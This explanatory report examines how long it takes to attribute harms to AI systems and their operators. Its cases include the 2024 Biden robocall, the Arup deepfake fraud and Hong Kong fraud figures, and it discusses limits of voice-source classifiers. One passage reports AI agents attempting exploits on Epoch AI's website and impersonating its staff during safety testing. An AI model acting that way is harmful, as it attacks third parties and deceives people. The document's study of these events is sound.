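# How long it takes to attribute real-world harms to specific AI systems

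## What attribution means and how delay is measured

Attribution means establishing, with a stated level of confidence, what or who produced a harmful output or action. This is often harder for AI systems than for forged letters or faulty brakes, because several parties may stand between the victim and the cause. A developer trains the model, a vendor hosts it and holds the records of its use, and an operator deploys or directs the system. The operator usually reaches the model through a vendor account, which may have been opened under a false name, but an operator who runs a freely downloadable model doesn't need a vendor.

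A Facebook video appeared to show Erik Brecelj, a Slovenian surgeon, recommending Detoxil Water, a supposed remedy for parasites that he has never endorsed. The Medical Chamber of Slovenia published a warning, which the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms involving AI, added in November 2026. According to the chamber, someone had used AI to alter a real recording. This made the video a deepfake, which is synthetic audio, image or video that passes for a real person's voice or likeness. The chamber notified the police, the medicines regulator and the inspection authorities, but it could describe the people responsible only as "unknown advertisers" and did not name the AI tool used.

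### Four questions

Asking who was behind the Brecelj video involves four questions: whether AI was involved, which system it was, which operator ran it, and who is legally responsible. The chamber was confident that AI was involved but could not answer the other three. System attribution means naming the AI model or product, and operator attribution means naming the person or organisation that ran it when the harm occurred.

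It can be hard to establish even whether AI was involved when the harm is a decision or an injury and there is no video to inspect. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, acknowledge that this counterfactual question sometimes cannot be answered.

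The answers also arrive in no fixed order. In May 2023 a patient had a stroke during a sinus operation that involved TruDi, an AI-enabled surgical navigation system. The people in the operating room almost certainly knew which product it was. But when *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed the case in August 2026, the system's part in the stroke was still only alleged. System attribution was at least three years ahead of any settled view on cause or liability.

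On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that began in 2022 and allegedly used voice cloning to help take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. Although the alleged operators have been identified, the title of the AI Incident Database entry describes the tool only as "AI voice-changing software". Prosecutors have to prove fraud, which may not require establishing which product made the voices.

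Sometimes one party knows which AI system was involved in an incident, but another will not name it. In late October 2026, AI agents (systems that act through tools such as browsers, code or messages with little human direction) attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Within weeks, Epoch named the operator, the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs, but declined to name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. Trajectory presumably knows which models they were, since it ran the tests.

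### Five dates

Five dates are enough to describe the course of a case, provided that each has a fixed meaning.

| Date | Meaning |
|---|---|
| First harmful act | The earliest output or action that did harm, or that opened the episode in which harm followed |
| Detection | The day the victim, a vendor or anyone else outside the offending party first notices the harm, whether or not they suspect AI |
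| Private attribution | The day an investigator, vendor or victim first has evidence that names the system or the operator, without publishing it |
| Public attribution | The day someone publishes that name with grounds for it |
| Legal finding | The day a court or regulator with power to decide holds a named party responsible |

Attribution delay is the time from the first harmful act to a given attribution. Private and public attribution can each concern the system or the operator, so a single case can have four different delays. A quoted figure means little unless it is clear which delay it measures. An indictment or a lawsuit may attribute harm publicly, but it is not a legal finding. Some of the dates in a case may coincide. For example, a vendor that spots abuse in its own logs (time-stamped records of a system's inputs, outputs or actions) may detect the harm and identify the account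 within the same hour.

The Taiwanese case shows how much the measured delay depends on the choice of endpoints. The ring started in 2022, between three years and eight months and four years and eight months before the indictment, and the range exists only because the starting month is unknown. The ring may have started using voice cloning after it started committing fraud, in which case the delay for the AI harm should be measured from the later date. Prosecutors must have identified their suspects before charging them, so private operator attribution came earlier than the public date suggests, though it is not known how much earlier.

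Measuring delay from detection gives a shorter figure, which is fairer for some purposes because nobody can investigate a harm that nobody has noticed. It shows how well investigators perform once they are alerted. Measuring from the first harmful act shows how long the responsible party went unidentified, which is what matters to the people harmed in the meantime. Detection is itself uneven. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

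For some harms, even the starting date is a matter of judgement. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm ended, given that many children went into foster care.

### Cases that are still open

A case is censored if nobody had attributed it when it was last observed. Its final delay is unknown, but we can give a minimum. For example, if the harm began 400 days ago and the operator is still unidentified, the delay to operator attribution is more than 400 days. It is a mistake to drop censored cases because they have no end date.

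In a hypothetical set of ten cases, investigators solve six, after 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 and 200 days, and the other four are still open at day 400. The median delay is 45 days among the solved cases. Among all ten it is 145 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, regardless of how the open cases end. Including the open cases also raises the mean from 68 days to at least 201. Leaving them out makes investigators look about three times as fast as they were, and the distortion grows with the share of cases they fail to solve.

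Statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier estimator when cases have been observed for different lengths of time, as real cases have. At each time *t* when an attribution occurs, let *n* be the number of cases still open and under observation just before *t*, and *d* the number attributed at *t*. The estimated share still unattributed is the running product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all such times. A case observed for only 30 days without being attributed counts towards *n* until day 30 and then drops out. The method assumes that cases that drop out had the same prospects of attribution as those that remain under observation. This is doubtful here, because reporters and police may well stop following a case because it looks hopeless. If they do, the estimated delay is too short even with this method.

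If a harm began in October 2026 and someone had attributed it by early December, the delay was at most about ten weeks. A sample of only this autumn's solved cases would therefore show fast attribution even if attribution usually takes much longer. No estimator can recover harms that nobody detected or reported, because they are not in the sample.

### What incident databases record

Databases of AI incidents are the obvious source of dates, and they have grown quickly. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*; until 2022 the yearly figure had stayed under 100. These totals change as editors add older events to past years. A separate OECD monitor automatically gathers news in many languages, and its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. By early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,660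 incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm).

Neither series measures how often AI does harm. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit and review reports, mostly from English-language media, so it over-represents events that made news. Atherton, one of its editors, says the clusters among the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For instance, a search of Kosovan media produced a cluster of entries from Kosovo. The same batch included a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, about five years before it was added to the database.

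Each entry has fields for the developer, the deployer (roughly the operator), the harmed parties, the implicated systems and a single incident date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event or, if that is unavailable, the date harm first occurred, then a filing or first-report date, and the publication date only as a last resort. The dates of two entries can therefore mean different things. The entry for a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager is dated 13 July 2026, and anyone who measured delay from that date could miss most of the episode. Editors may add notes on later developments, but no field records the date on which someone identified the system or the operator.

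Under the guide, editors also omit routine "Unknown" tags. This keeps records tidier but will make it harder to tell whether a blank field means that nobody knows the answer or that nobody looked for it. The entries record allegations, and a name in the developer field does not amount to an attribution with stated confidence.

The OECD's monitor is worse suited to measuring this delay. Its software attaches news articles to an event for four days. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that later articles are likely to be grouped under a separate event. A story that named the operator six months after the harm would probably be recorded as a separate event, and the monitor would not show how long attribution took.

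### How often the responsible parties are known

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) come closest to a broad count of attribution in *From Incidents to Insights*. They downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted every incident by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether the two were the same party, and tagged the groups harmed. They then read the 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a public response, and grouped similar incidents to see which kinds drew a response.

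Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents. Neither was known in 9.4%, or about 90 incidents. Of those, 80% involved deepfakes, most of them shared anonymously on social media. In the remaining roughly 19% of incidents, only one party was known.

Many of the incidents in the 71.5% were easy to attribute. In almost 45% of all incidents, the same organisation had built and deployed the system, as when a Tesla crashes on Autopilot or TikTok's feed promotes false news, and the product carries its maker's name. Attribution is harder when someone unconnected to the developer uses its tool, and such cases have become more common. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports for TIME that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. This is consistent with the 9.4%, because Booth counts every incident with an unknown developer,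 including those whose deployer is known, and covers only the years when deepfakes multiplied. Atherton told Booth that developers go unidentified because, when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, press reports implicate Meta and leave out the tool used to make it.

An investigation can stall at the start, as it did in one case that Richards and colleagues follow closely. Fake nude images of female students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated over the summer of 2023, and the school learned of them that October. Some students and staff said they had seen the images in private group chats, but police recovered none. Without a file, no one could trace the images to a generator, and it was also harder to find whoever had made them.

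The study also found that having a known developer or deployer does not guarantee a response. Incidents with the same developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with neither party known made up 29% of those with a tagged response, three times their share of the database. Most of these responses came from victims, schools and legislators. Only 5 of the 163 reports tagged as responses were official statements by a developer or deployer. The 29% is about 14 incidents, and the press chose several of them for their notoriety, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

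The study's main limitation for measuring delay is that it is a snapshot. It gives the share of incidents with a known party on one day in March 2025, but not how long each attribution took. Some of the roughly 90 incidents with no known party may have been attributed since.

No published study appears to measure attribution delay across AI incidents directly. In a July 2026 review of the field, Sidhu and colleagues describe work on recurring types of harm, causes and accountability, but none that times the steps between a harm and the identification of its source. Current reporting forms would not supply the data either. The European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but defines none of them. Turri and Dzombak (2023) compared three incident databases in *Why We Need to Know More* and found that one included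 beginning and ending dates, while the other two included only a year.

Anyone measuring these delays must therefore reconstruct each one from court filings, company statements and news reports, and two careful readers may disagree. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in the same ten incidents from the same documents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Dates are less subjective than severity, but MIT's researchers put part of the disagreement down to incomplete incident reports, which can also lack the dates needed to measure delay.

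## The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state got a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. A political consultant had paid an acquaintance to make the message with text-to-speech software. The dates in this case are unusually complete because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, obtained the emails and text messages of the people involved. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the times of several of these messages to the minute.

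### Day by day

On Friday 19 January, the consultant, Steve Kramer, asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that sends recorded messages, for a Sunday-night robocall. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to the acquaintance, a New Orleans magician whom PolitiFact names as Paul Carpenter. Carpenter made two versions with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

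Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls on Sunday, the last at 7:12 p.m. On Kramer's instructions, the caller ID showed the personal number of Kathy Sullivan. Sullivan was a former chair of the state Democratic Party who helped run a write-in campaign for Biden (Fortune, 2024). Confused voters began calling her at about 6:17 p.m., and one of them told her about the Biden message that evening, so detection took a few hours at most. She reported the message to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

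| Date | Days after the calls | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2024 | 4 | Pindrop, a voice-security company, names ElevenLabs as the likely generator (public system attribution) |
| By 27 January | At most 6 | ElevenLabs reportedly traces and suspends the account (private operator attribution by the vendor) |
| By 31 January | At most 10 | Traceback identifies the carrier, Lingo Telecom, and its customer, Life Corporation |
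| 6 February | 16 | New Hampshire publicly names Life and Lingo |
| By 7 February | At most 17 | Life names Kramer in answer to a subpoena (private operator attribution by investigators) |
| 23 February | 33 | Carpenter says publicly that he made the audio for Kramer (public operator attribution) |
| 26 February | 36 | Kramer accepts responsibility |
| 30 September | 253 | The FCC releases its order fining Kramer $6 million |
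| 21 November 2025 | 670 | A federal judge enters judgment against Kramer |

Both men were operators, since Carpenter ran the generator and Kramer directed its use. The sound of the message pointed to ElevenLabs and from there to an account, presumably Carpenter's, while the phone records pointed to Kramer.

The evidence that ElevenLabs suspended the account is weaker than the rest. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) attributed the suspension report to one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and ElevenLabs declined to comment on specific incidents. If the source was right, ElevenLabs found the account within two days of Pindrop's announcement.

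On 29 February, Kramer told investigators from the FCC and the state that choosing Sullivan's number had been his idea alone. He had a contract to get one of Biden's rivals, Dean Phillips, onto the ballot in two other states, but he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

### Tracing the phone calls

The robocall could be traced even though its caller ID was false. A caller can display almost any number, but telephone traceback relies on the carriers' records of who handed each call to whom. According to a declaration by Carpenter that the FCC cites, Kramer told him that nobody could trace the call because of the false caller ID.

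An investigator starts with specific calls, recording the number that received each one and the time. Two call-monitoring services, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped identify the calls in this case. The state then requested tracebacks from the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that the FCC has registered for this work. The group asks the carrier that delivered the call to the voter which company passed it on, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches a carrier that took the call from a customer rather than another carrier. This originating provider should know who the customer is because it has to bill them.

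Lingo Telecom, based in Texas, was the originating provider for many of the Biden calls. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation, also in Texas. In a subpoena response dated 7 February, Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting had used Life's equipment to place the calls. Life and Voice Broadcasting share ownership, and Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer.

On 6 February, the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) that it had identified "the source" of the calls as Life and Walter Monk. This was correct for the phone traffic, but Life was an intermediary, and the department said it was still investigating whether anyone else had directed the company. The FCC had Kramer's name on 7 February, but the public learned it only on 23 February, when Carpenter spoke to NBC News. Someone relying only on press reports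 would therefore conclude that it took 33 days to identify the operator, about twice as long as investigators needed.

Traceback would have worked the same way if Kramer had hired a human impressionist, and it could not show which AI system had made the voice.

### Tracing the voice

Source tracing means inferring which generator made a synthetic recording. Text-to-speech systems commonly predict acoustic features from a script, then use a vocoder to turn those features into sound. These stages can leave small regularities that human speech lacks and that differ between designs. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, reports that the traces in the Biden recording were strongest in phrases with many fricatives, such as the "f" sounds in "preference" and "difference". They were also strong in sentences that Biden had probably never spoken, such as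 the instruction to press two.

Balasubramaniyan, Pindrop's chief executive, says his team removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip and reduced it to the sampling rate of a phone call, so that they would not rely on high frequencies that a phone line removes. They then scored the clip in 155 quarter-second segments. A neural network turned the audio into a numerical fingerprint, which the team compared with those of 122 known text-to-speech (TTS) systems. They found a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components".

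That qualification limits the finding to a family of systems. The 99% also comes from Pindrop's own model, and the post does not include the model's error rate for identifying generators from phone recordings. Pindrop sells deepfake detection, so it had a commercial reason to announce a confident answer quickly.

As a check, Balasubramaniyan cites ElevenLabs' own classifier, which gave an 84% probability that ElevenLabs had produced the clip. However, Murphy and colleagues obtained that figure only with audio that Pindrop had cleaned. When they ran the recording from the attorney general's office through the same tool, it returned 2%. Other detectors classified the recording as a deepfake but could not identify the generator. Carpenter provided better confirmation 29 days after Pindrop's post, when he said he had used ElevenLabs. The FCC's finding on this point cites Pindrop's post and the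 NBC interview, but no records from ElevenLabs.

#### How a classifier recognises a generator

Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, describe a recent classifier in enough detail to show how the method works. They used MLAAD, a public dataset with 678 hours of synthetic speech from 140 generators in 51 languages. A large network, already trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech, converts each recording into a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers left that network unchanged. They trained a small layer on top of it, along with one reference point *p*ₖ for each known generator *k*. Training pulls each recording towards the reference point of the generator that made it and pushes it away from the others. For a new recording *x*, the classifier calculates

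*s*ₖ = cosine of the angle between *x* and *p*ₖ

and names the generator with the highest score.

The classifier identified the correct generator out of 120 known ones 98.23% of the time. Many of its errors were between versions of the same design, such as Llasa-1B and Llasa-3B. Merging such versions, which left 110 classes, raised accuracy to 99.76% but made the answers less specific. If several companies offer the same design, identifying the design may not show which company holds the relevant account records.

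#### Generators outside the training set

A classifier that must choose among known generators will misattribute every recording from a new one. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) calls such methods unsuitable for real-world use, because nobody can collect samples from every generator in advance.

Neamtu and colleagues deal with this by allowing the answer "unknown" when even the best match is poor (1 − max *s*ₖ is above a threshold). They set the threshold to catch 95% of recordings from ten generators kept out of training, then tested it on ten more. At that setting, the classifier wrongly rejected 2.04% of recordings from known generators. Without merging versions, the best comparable figure was 9.59%. On an older edition of the dataset, the method was 89% accurate on recordings from unfamiliar generators, compared with 45% for an earlier method.

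These are good results, but how far an investigator can trust a named match depends on how common unfamiliar generators are. Suppose the classifier performs as it did in testing on 1,000 recordings, 900 of them from generators it has never seen. It would recognize 95% of those 900 as unfamiliar and give the other 45 a wrong name. It would correctly name about 98 of the 100 recordings from familiar generators, so nearly a third of all the names it gave would be wrong.

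An alternative is source verification, in which an investigator compares the suspect recording with samples from one suspected generator to determine whether the same system made both. The investigator can add a new generator without retraining on all the others, but someone must first suspect the right one. Samples may also go out of date. Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026) found in *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models* that small changes to the vocoder, the text, the speaker or the saved version of a model can affect attribution.

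#### Compression and phone lines

Investigators rarely receive a clean file. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, trained several classifiers on clean speech and measured how much worse they performed on compressed speech. The measure was macro-F1. For each generator, it combines how often the classifier is right when it names that generator with the share of that generator's recordings it finds, then averages the results across generators. A perfect score is 1.

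On a standard set of text-to-speech recordings, one classifier scored 0.97 with clean audio. Its score fell 61 points, to about 0.36, after heavy compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls. With only three to five candidate generators, guessing would have scored roughly 0.2 to 0.33. A second classifier's score fell 53.5 points under heavy MP3 compression but showed no measurable drop in the mildest condition. Shi also tested a small-scale version of the method Neamtu and colleagues use, and it lost 63 points in its worst condition.

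These are worst cases, because the harshest settings used 6 to 8 kilobits per second, whereas a conventional digital phone line carries 64. The recordings in the text-to-speech test also formed only 45 independent groups. But Shi compressed each recording only once, and a clip that passes through a phone call, a voicemail system and a messaging app may be compressed several times. The classifiers' scores on clean audio were a poor guide to how badly they would do on compressed audio.

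The same problem arose on a real phone line with the robocall. When Murphy and colleagues used the ElevenLabs tool, it recognised the audio only after Pindrop had cleaned it. Recording the message from a call had also removed some metadata and perhaps any provenance data (a watermark or signed metadata that records where a file came from).

### Fines, an acquittal and an unpaid judgment

By the end of February 2024 Kramer had admitted everything needed to attribute the robocall to him, but the legal process had barely begun. On 23 May the FCC proposed a $6 million fine against him, and New Hampshire announced his indictment for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Sullivan told Fortune that she hoped the swift action would deter others.

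Lingo settled first, agreeing in August 2024 to pay $1 million and to check more carefully who its customers were. The FCC had proposed a $2 million penalty for apparent breaches of its caller ID rules.

Kramer confirmed by email that he had received notice of his proposed fine but did not contest it. The FCC imposed the full amount in September 2024. It had set the fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it verified, then doubled the total because of how serious the conduct was. The offence was using a misleading caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm, which would have been illegal even without a cloned voice.

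On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer admitted in court that he had arranged the calls, so attribution was not in dispute. He argued that the law against voter suppression did not apply. As the Associated Press explained in *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*, the Democratic National Committee had not approved the primary's date, and Kramer argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll. He also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

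The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and three voters who received the calls had meanwhile sued Kramer and the companies in federal court. The plaintiffs agreed to drop their claims against Lingo in March 2025. Soon afterwards, Life and Voice Broadcasting both accepted a consent judgment in which they acknowledged that the robocall had the potential to intimidate voters (League of Women Voters, 2025).

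Kramer never answered the lawsuit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal did not protect him, since the civil claims arose under different statutes and required only a preponderance of the evidence. The magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters: $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, tripled because the magistrate, relying on the FCC's findings, found that Kramer had acted knowingly. A district judge approved the recommendation, including an injunction against similar conduct, in the court's *Order* (2025) of 21 November.

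Four days later Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the $22,500. He had also refused to pay the FCC's fine. There appears to be no public report since then that he has paid anything or that the government has sued to collect the fine.

A Supreme Court decision of 4 June 2026 has made the fine look weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), recipients may choose to pay an FCC penalty, but it does not bind them until the Justice Department proves the case afresh before a jury. No interest accrues in the meantime. The department has five years from the order to sue, so it has until late September 2029 in Kramer's case.

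The ruling also affects which date to use for the legal finding. The FCC issued its order after 253 days, but it could not bind Kramer on its own, so the first binding decision against him was the civil judgment, after 670 days. Publicly identifying the operator took about 5% of that time.

### Why attribution was quick

The victim's fame helped at the start, because the White House could confirm on the first day that the president had not recorded the message, and news outlets covered it immediately. The person whose number Kramer spoofed was an experienced political figure who recognised an attempt at voter suppression and knew where to report it. The attorney general's office also had a recording, which it gave to Bloomberg on 22 January. Pindrop needed a file to analyse the voice, and the police in the Westfield school case never obtained one.

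The carriers probably mattered most for identifying Kramer. They had records of the calls, and the FCC could demand answers from them and threaten their business. On 6 February the FCC warned Lingo that other phone companies could refuse its traffic if Lingo did not deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. Kramer had also made little effort to hide from his suppliers. He placed the order as Voice Broadcasting's client and sent his instructions by email, and his father's Venmo payment to Carpenter left a record.

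It is less clear how much ElevenLabs' records helped. The company required a credit card for voice cloning, so it could connect an account to a person, and it reportedly did so within days. But Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether it had passed the details to the state, and on 6 February the New Hampshire Department of Justice still could not confirm press reports that the message came from ElevenLabs. On the public record, investigators reached Kramer through the phone companies' data, and the only known result of ElevenLabs' data is that someone lost an account.

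If Carpenter had run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, there would have been no vendor account to suspend and the AI system would have been harder to identify, but investigators would still have traced the calls to Kramer in about the same time. If the audio had instead been posted anonymously on social media, there would have been no calls to trace. The ElevenLabs account would have been one of the few leads, and it would probably have led first to Carpenter, the magician who made the recording for $150.

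## The Arup video-call fraud

In the same month as the New Hampshire robocall, fraudsters used deepfakes of senior staff to take HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. Almost three years later, nobody appears to have publicly named the people responsible or the software they used.

### What happened, and what is still unknown

In mid-January 2024 an Arup finance employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. According to Fortune (2024), the employee had doubts but put them aside after a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other staff. Police later said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake (Kong, *‘Everyone looked real’*). Over about a week the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Dezeen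 reported that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January.

Police concluded that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips of the executive, although some accounts, including one by ETC Journal (2025), describe the call as a real-time deepfake. Hong Kong's security secretary reported the police finding to legislators in a written reply on 26 June 2024 (the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*), adding that "there was actually no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". The fake executive gave his orders, then the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. Prerecording makes the tool harder to identify, because the fraudsters could have used software too slow for a live conversation.

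Police publicised the case in early February without naming the company. On 17 May, 109 days after the fraud was reported to police, Arup confirmed that it was the victim but would not give details because the investigation was continuing, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

RTTNews' *Hong Kong-Based Multinational Company Loses $25 Mln In Deepfake Scam* reported six arrests, but police told AFP that they had arrested nobody (Hong Kong Free Press, 5 February 2024). The six may belong to other deepfake cases. In June 2026 Hong Kong police arrested 69 people over the laundering of HK$200 million, the same sum that Arup lost. That money came from investment scams, according to *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud* (Yu, 2026), so the match is probably a coincidence. ETC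 Journal still described the Arup fraudsters as unidentified in August 2025, and police appear to have announced no arrests since.

It is also unclear whether Arup got any money back. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reports that Arup's 2024 accounts recorded a £25 million cost from the fraud, and that Arup described the matter as resolved a year later. "Resolved" could mean that the firm recovered money, settled an insurance claim or had no further losses to record. Arup booked no exceptional item for the fraud in its 2025 accounts, which is weak evidence against a large recovery that year.

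Officials have described the tool only as "deepfake technology". In a Chinese-language post, the security company Trend Micro mentioned HeyGen, a commercial video generator, as an example of how easy such videos are to make, but did not identify it as the tool used in this case.

As of 5 December 2026, neither the system nor its operator had been publicly identified, so both public attribution delays are censored. By then, 1,041 days had passed since the police report, and about two weeks more since the first message. By comparison, Pindrop publicly named the likely generator of the Biden robocall after four days. Hong Kong police may know more than they have announced, so 1,041 days is a minimum only for the public delays.

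### Why the tool is hard to identify

There is no public sign that anyone recorded the Arup call, so investigators may have had no file to analyse. Any copy made on the employee's computer would have passed through the conferencing service's compression, which Shi's tests showed can ruin source tracing for speech. The conferencing service might have records of the account and network address behind the fake participants, but these would not show what had generated the video. The best evidence would be the original file on the fraudsters' computer. Investigators can usually examine that only once they have found the fraudsters, so in a case like this they may need to identify the operator before the system. In the robocall case, the system was identified before the operator because a usable recording was available within a day.

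Nobody has established whether the Arup fraudsters used a commercial deepfake service or ran open-source software themselves. If they ran it themselves, there are no vendor account records to search. After the fraud, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software. He said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that it took him about 45 minutes and that the result "wasn't particularly convincing". Preparing footage in advance would have been easier, since the fraudsters could discard bad takes.

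The criminals may also have used several tools. Arup says in its *Financial Statement 2024* that they used "fake voice, signatures and images". Police told The Standard that the scammer had also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. One program could have cloned the voice, another animated the faces and a third altered the signatures, while a person could have written the messages without any AI. In that case, an investigator who traced the voice to its generator would have identified only one of the systems involved. An incident database that listed only that product would lead readers to think the attribution was complete.

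#### Following the money across borders

The five accounts that received Arup's money were all in Hong Kong, which should have made the first step of tracing it easier. The public record does not show where the money went next. In similar frauds, the money has moved through many countries.

On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies around the world. According to the Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an employee would get an email from a supposed chief executive, then a call on which the group used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. A fake lawyer then told the employee where to send the money. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), citing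 the prosecutors' announcement, reports that the payments went to accounts in nine countries before the group converted them into cryptocurrency. The method resembles the Arup fraud, but prosecutors have not announced any link, and none of the six victims they described is an engineering firm.

Prosecutors say the scheme ran between 2024 and 2026, so they publicly identified its alleged operators roughly 22 to 34 months after it began. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) dates Soall's arrest in Spain to 17 June 2026, so investigators had identified at least one suspect 141 days before the announcement. Police arrested Hazan in Spain in August and Sheetrit in the UK in September, and extradition requests for all three were pending in November. The charges are wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering.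 Prosecutors called the technology "super intelligence" and, as in the Taiwanese voice-cloning case, did not name a product.

Investigators can sometimes recover money across borders when a victim reports quickly. On 25 March 2025, a victim in Singapore joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked chief executive and then followed instructions to transfer more than US$499,000. By 7 April, 13 days after the call, police in Singapore and Hong Kong had recovered over S$670,000, about the amount transferred, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). To freeze the money, the officers needed to know which account held it, and identifying the video generator would not have helped.

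#### Why police pursue accounts

Police have good reason to focus on bank accounts, because an account may still hold the victim's money and the bank has a record of who opened it. A bank deciding whether to block a transfer needs to know where the money is going, and rules on reimbursing victims rarely depend on which software the fraudsters used.

The results appear in another written reply, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* of 15 October 2025. Police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering in the first eight months of that year. About 70% of them, some 3,400 people, held "stooge accounts", which criminals borrow, rent or buy to receive stolen money. By the end of August 2025, courts had lengthened the sentences of 169 such account holders at the request of police, who began making these requests in late 2023. The maximum penalty for fraud is 14 years in prison whether or not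 the offender used AI.

Arresting the holder of a stooge account may not lead police to the operator, because the holder may never have met the fraudsters. In the robocall case, by contrast, phone records led to the client who had ordered the calls. Arresting the holders of the five Arup accounts would count as operator attribution only if police also showed that those people had directed the fraud.

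International cooperation has followed the same approach. Hong Kong belongs to FRONTIER+, a police platform with ten member countries and regions, founded in October 2024. Members arrested 1,858 people and froze more than 32,000 bank accounts in their first joint operation, in April 2025. They intercepted about HK$160 million, roughly 11% of the losses in the cases involved. The government gives no figure for how many of these frauds used AI.

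### Official figures on AI-enabled fraud

Hong Kong police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023 and counted only four cases through November 2024. They counted three up to the end of May 2024 and three between January and November 2024, with two cases falling in both periods. The second count comes from the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, a reply to legislators in December 2024.

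| Case | Start of the investigation | Money involved | Last reported outcome | Officials' description of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online loan applications, September 2022 to July 2023 | Police intelligence | HK$200,000 | Nine arrests in August 2023 | AI face-swapping programme |
| Arup, January 2024 | Victim's report | About HK$200 million | Under investigation in June 2024 | Deepfake technology |
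| Trading company, May 2024 | Apparently a victim's report | Nearly HK$4 million | Under investigation in June 2024 | Deepfake technology |
| Online dating and cryptocurrency syndicate, October 2024 | Police intelligence | More than HK$360 million | 27 arrests | Deepfake technology |

Police solved the two cases they found through their own intelligence work. The two that apparently began with a victim's report were still open when the government last gave their status. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one plausible reason for the difference is that officers who infiltrate or watch a syndicate already have suspects when they learn about the deepfakes. A victim can offer only messages, account numbers and a memory of a call.

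Officials described the software only by its type, even in the two solved cases, where police had suspects in custody and may also have had their computers. The published figures include the kind of fraud, the money involved and the arrests, but not the AI system, so they cannot be used to determine which products fraudsters favour or how long it takes to identify the system used.

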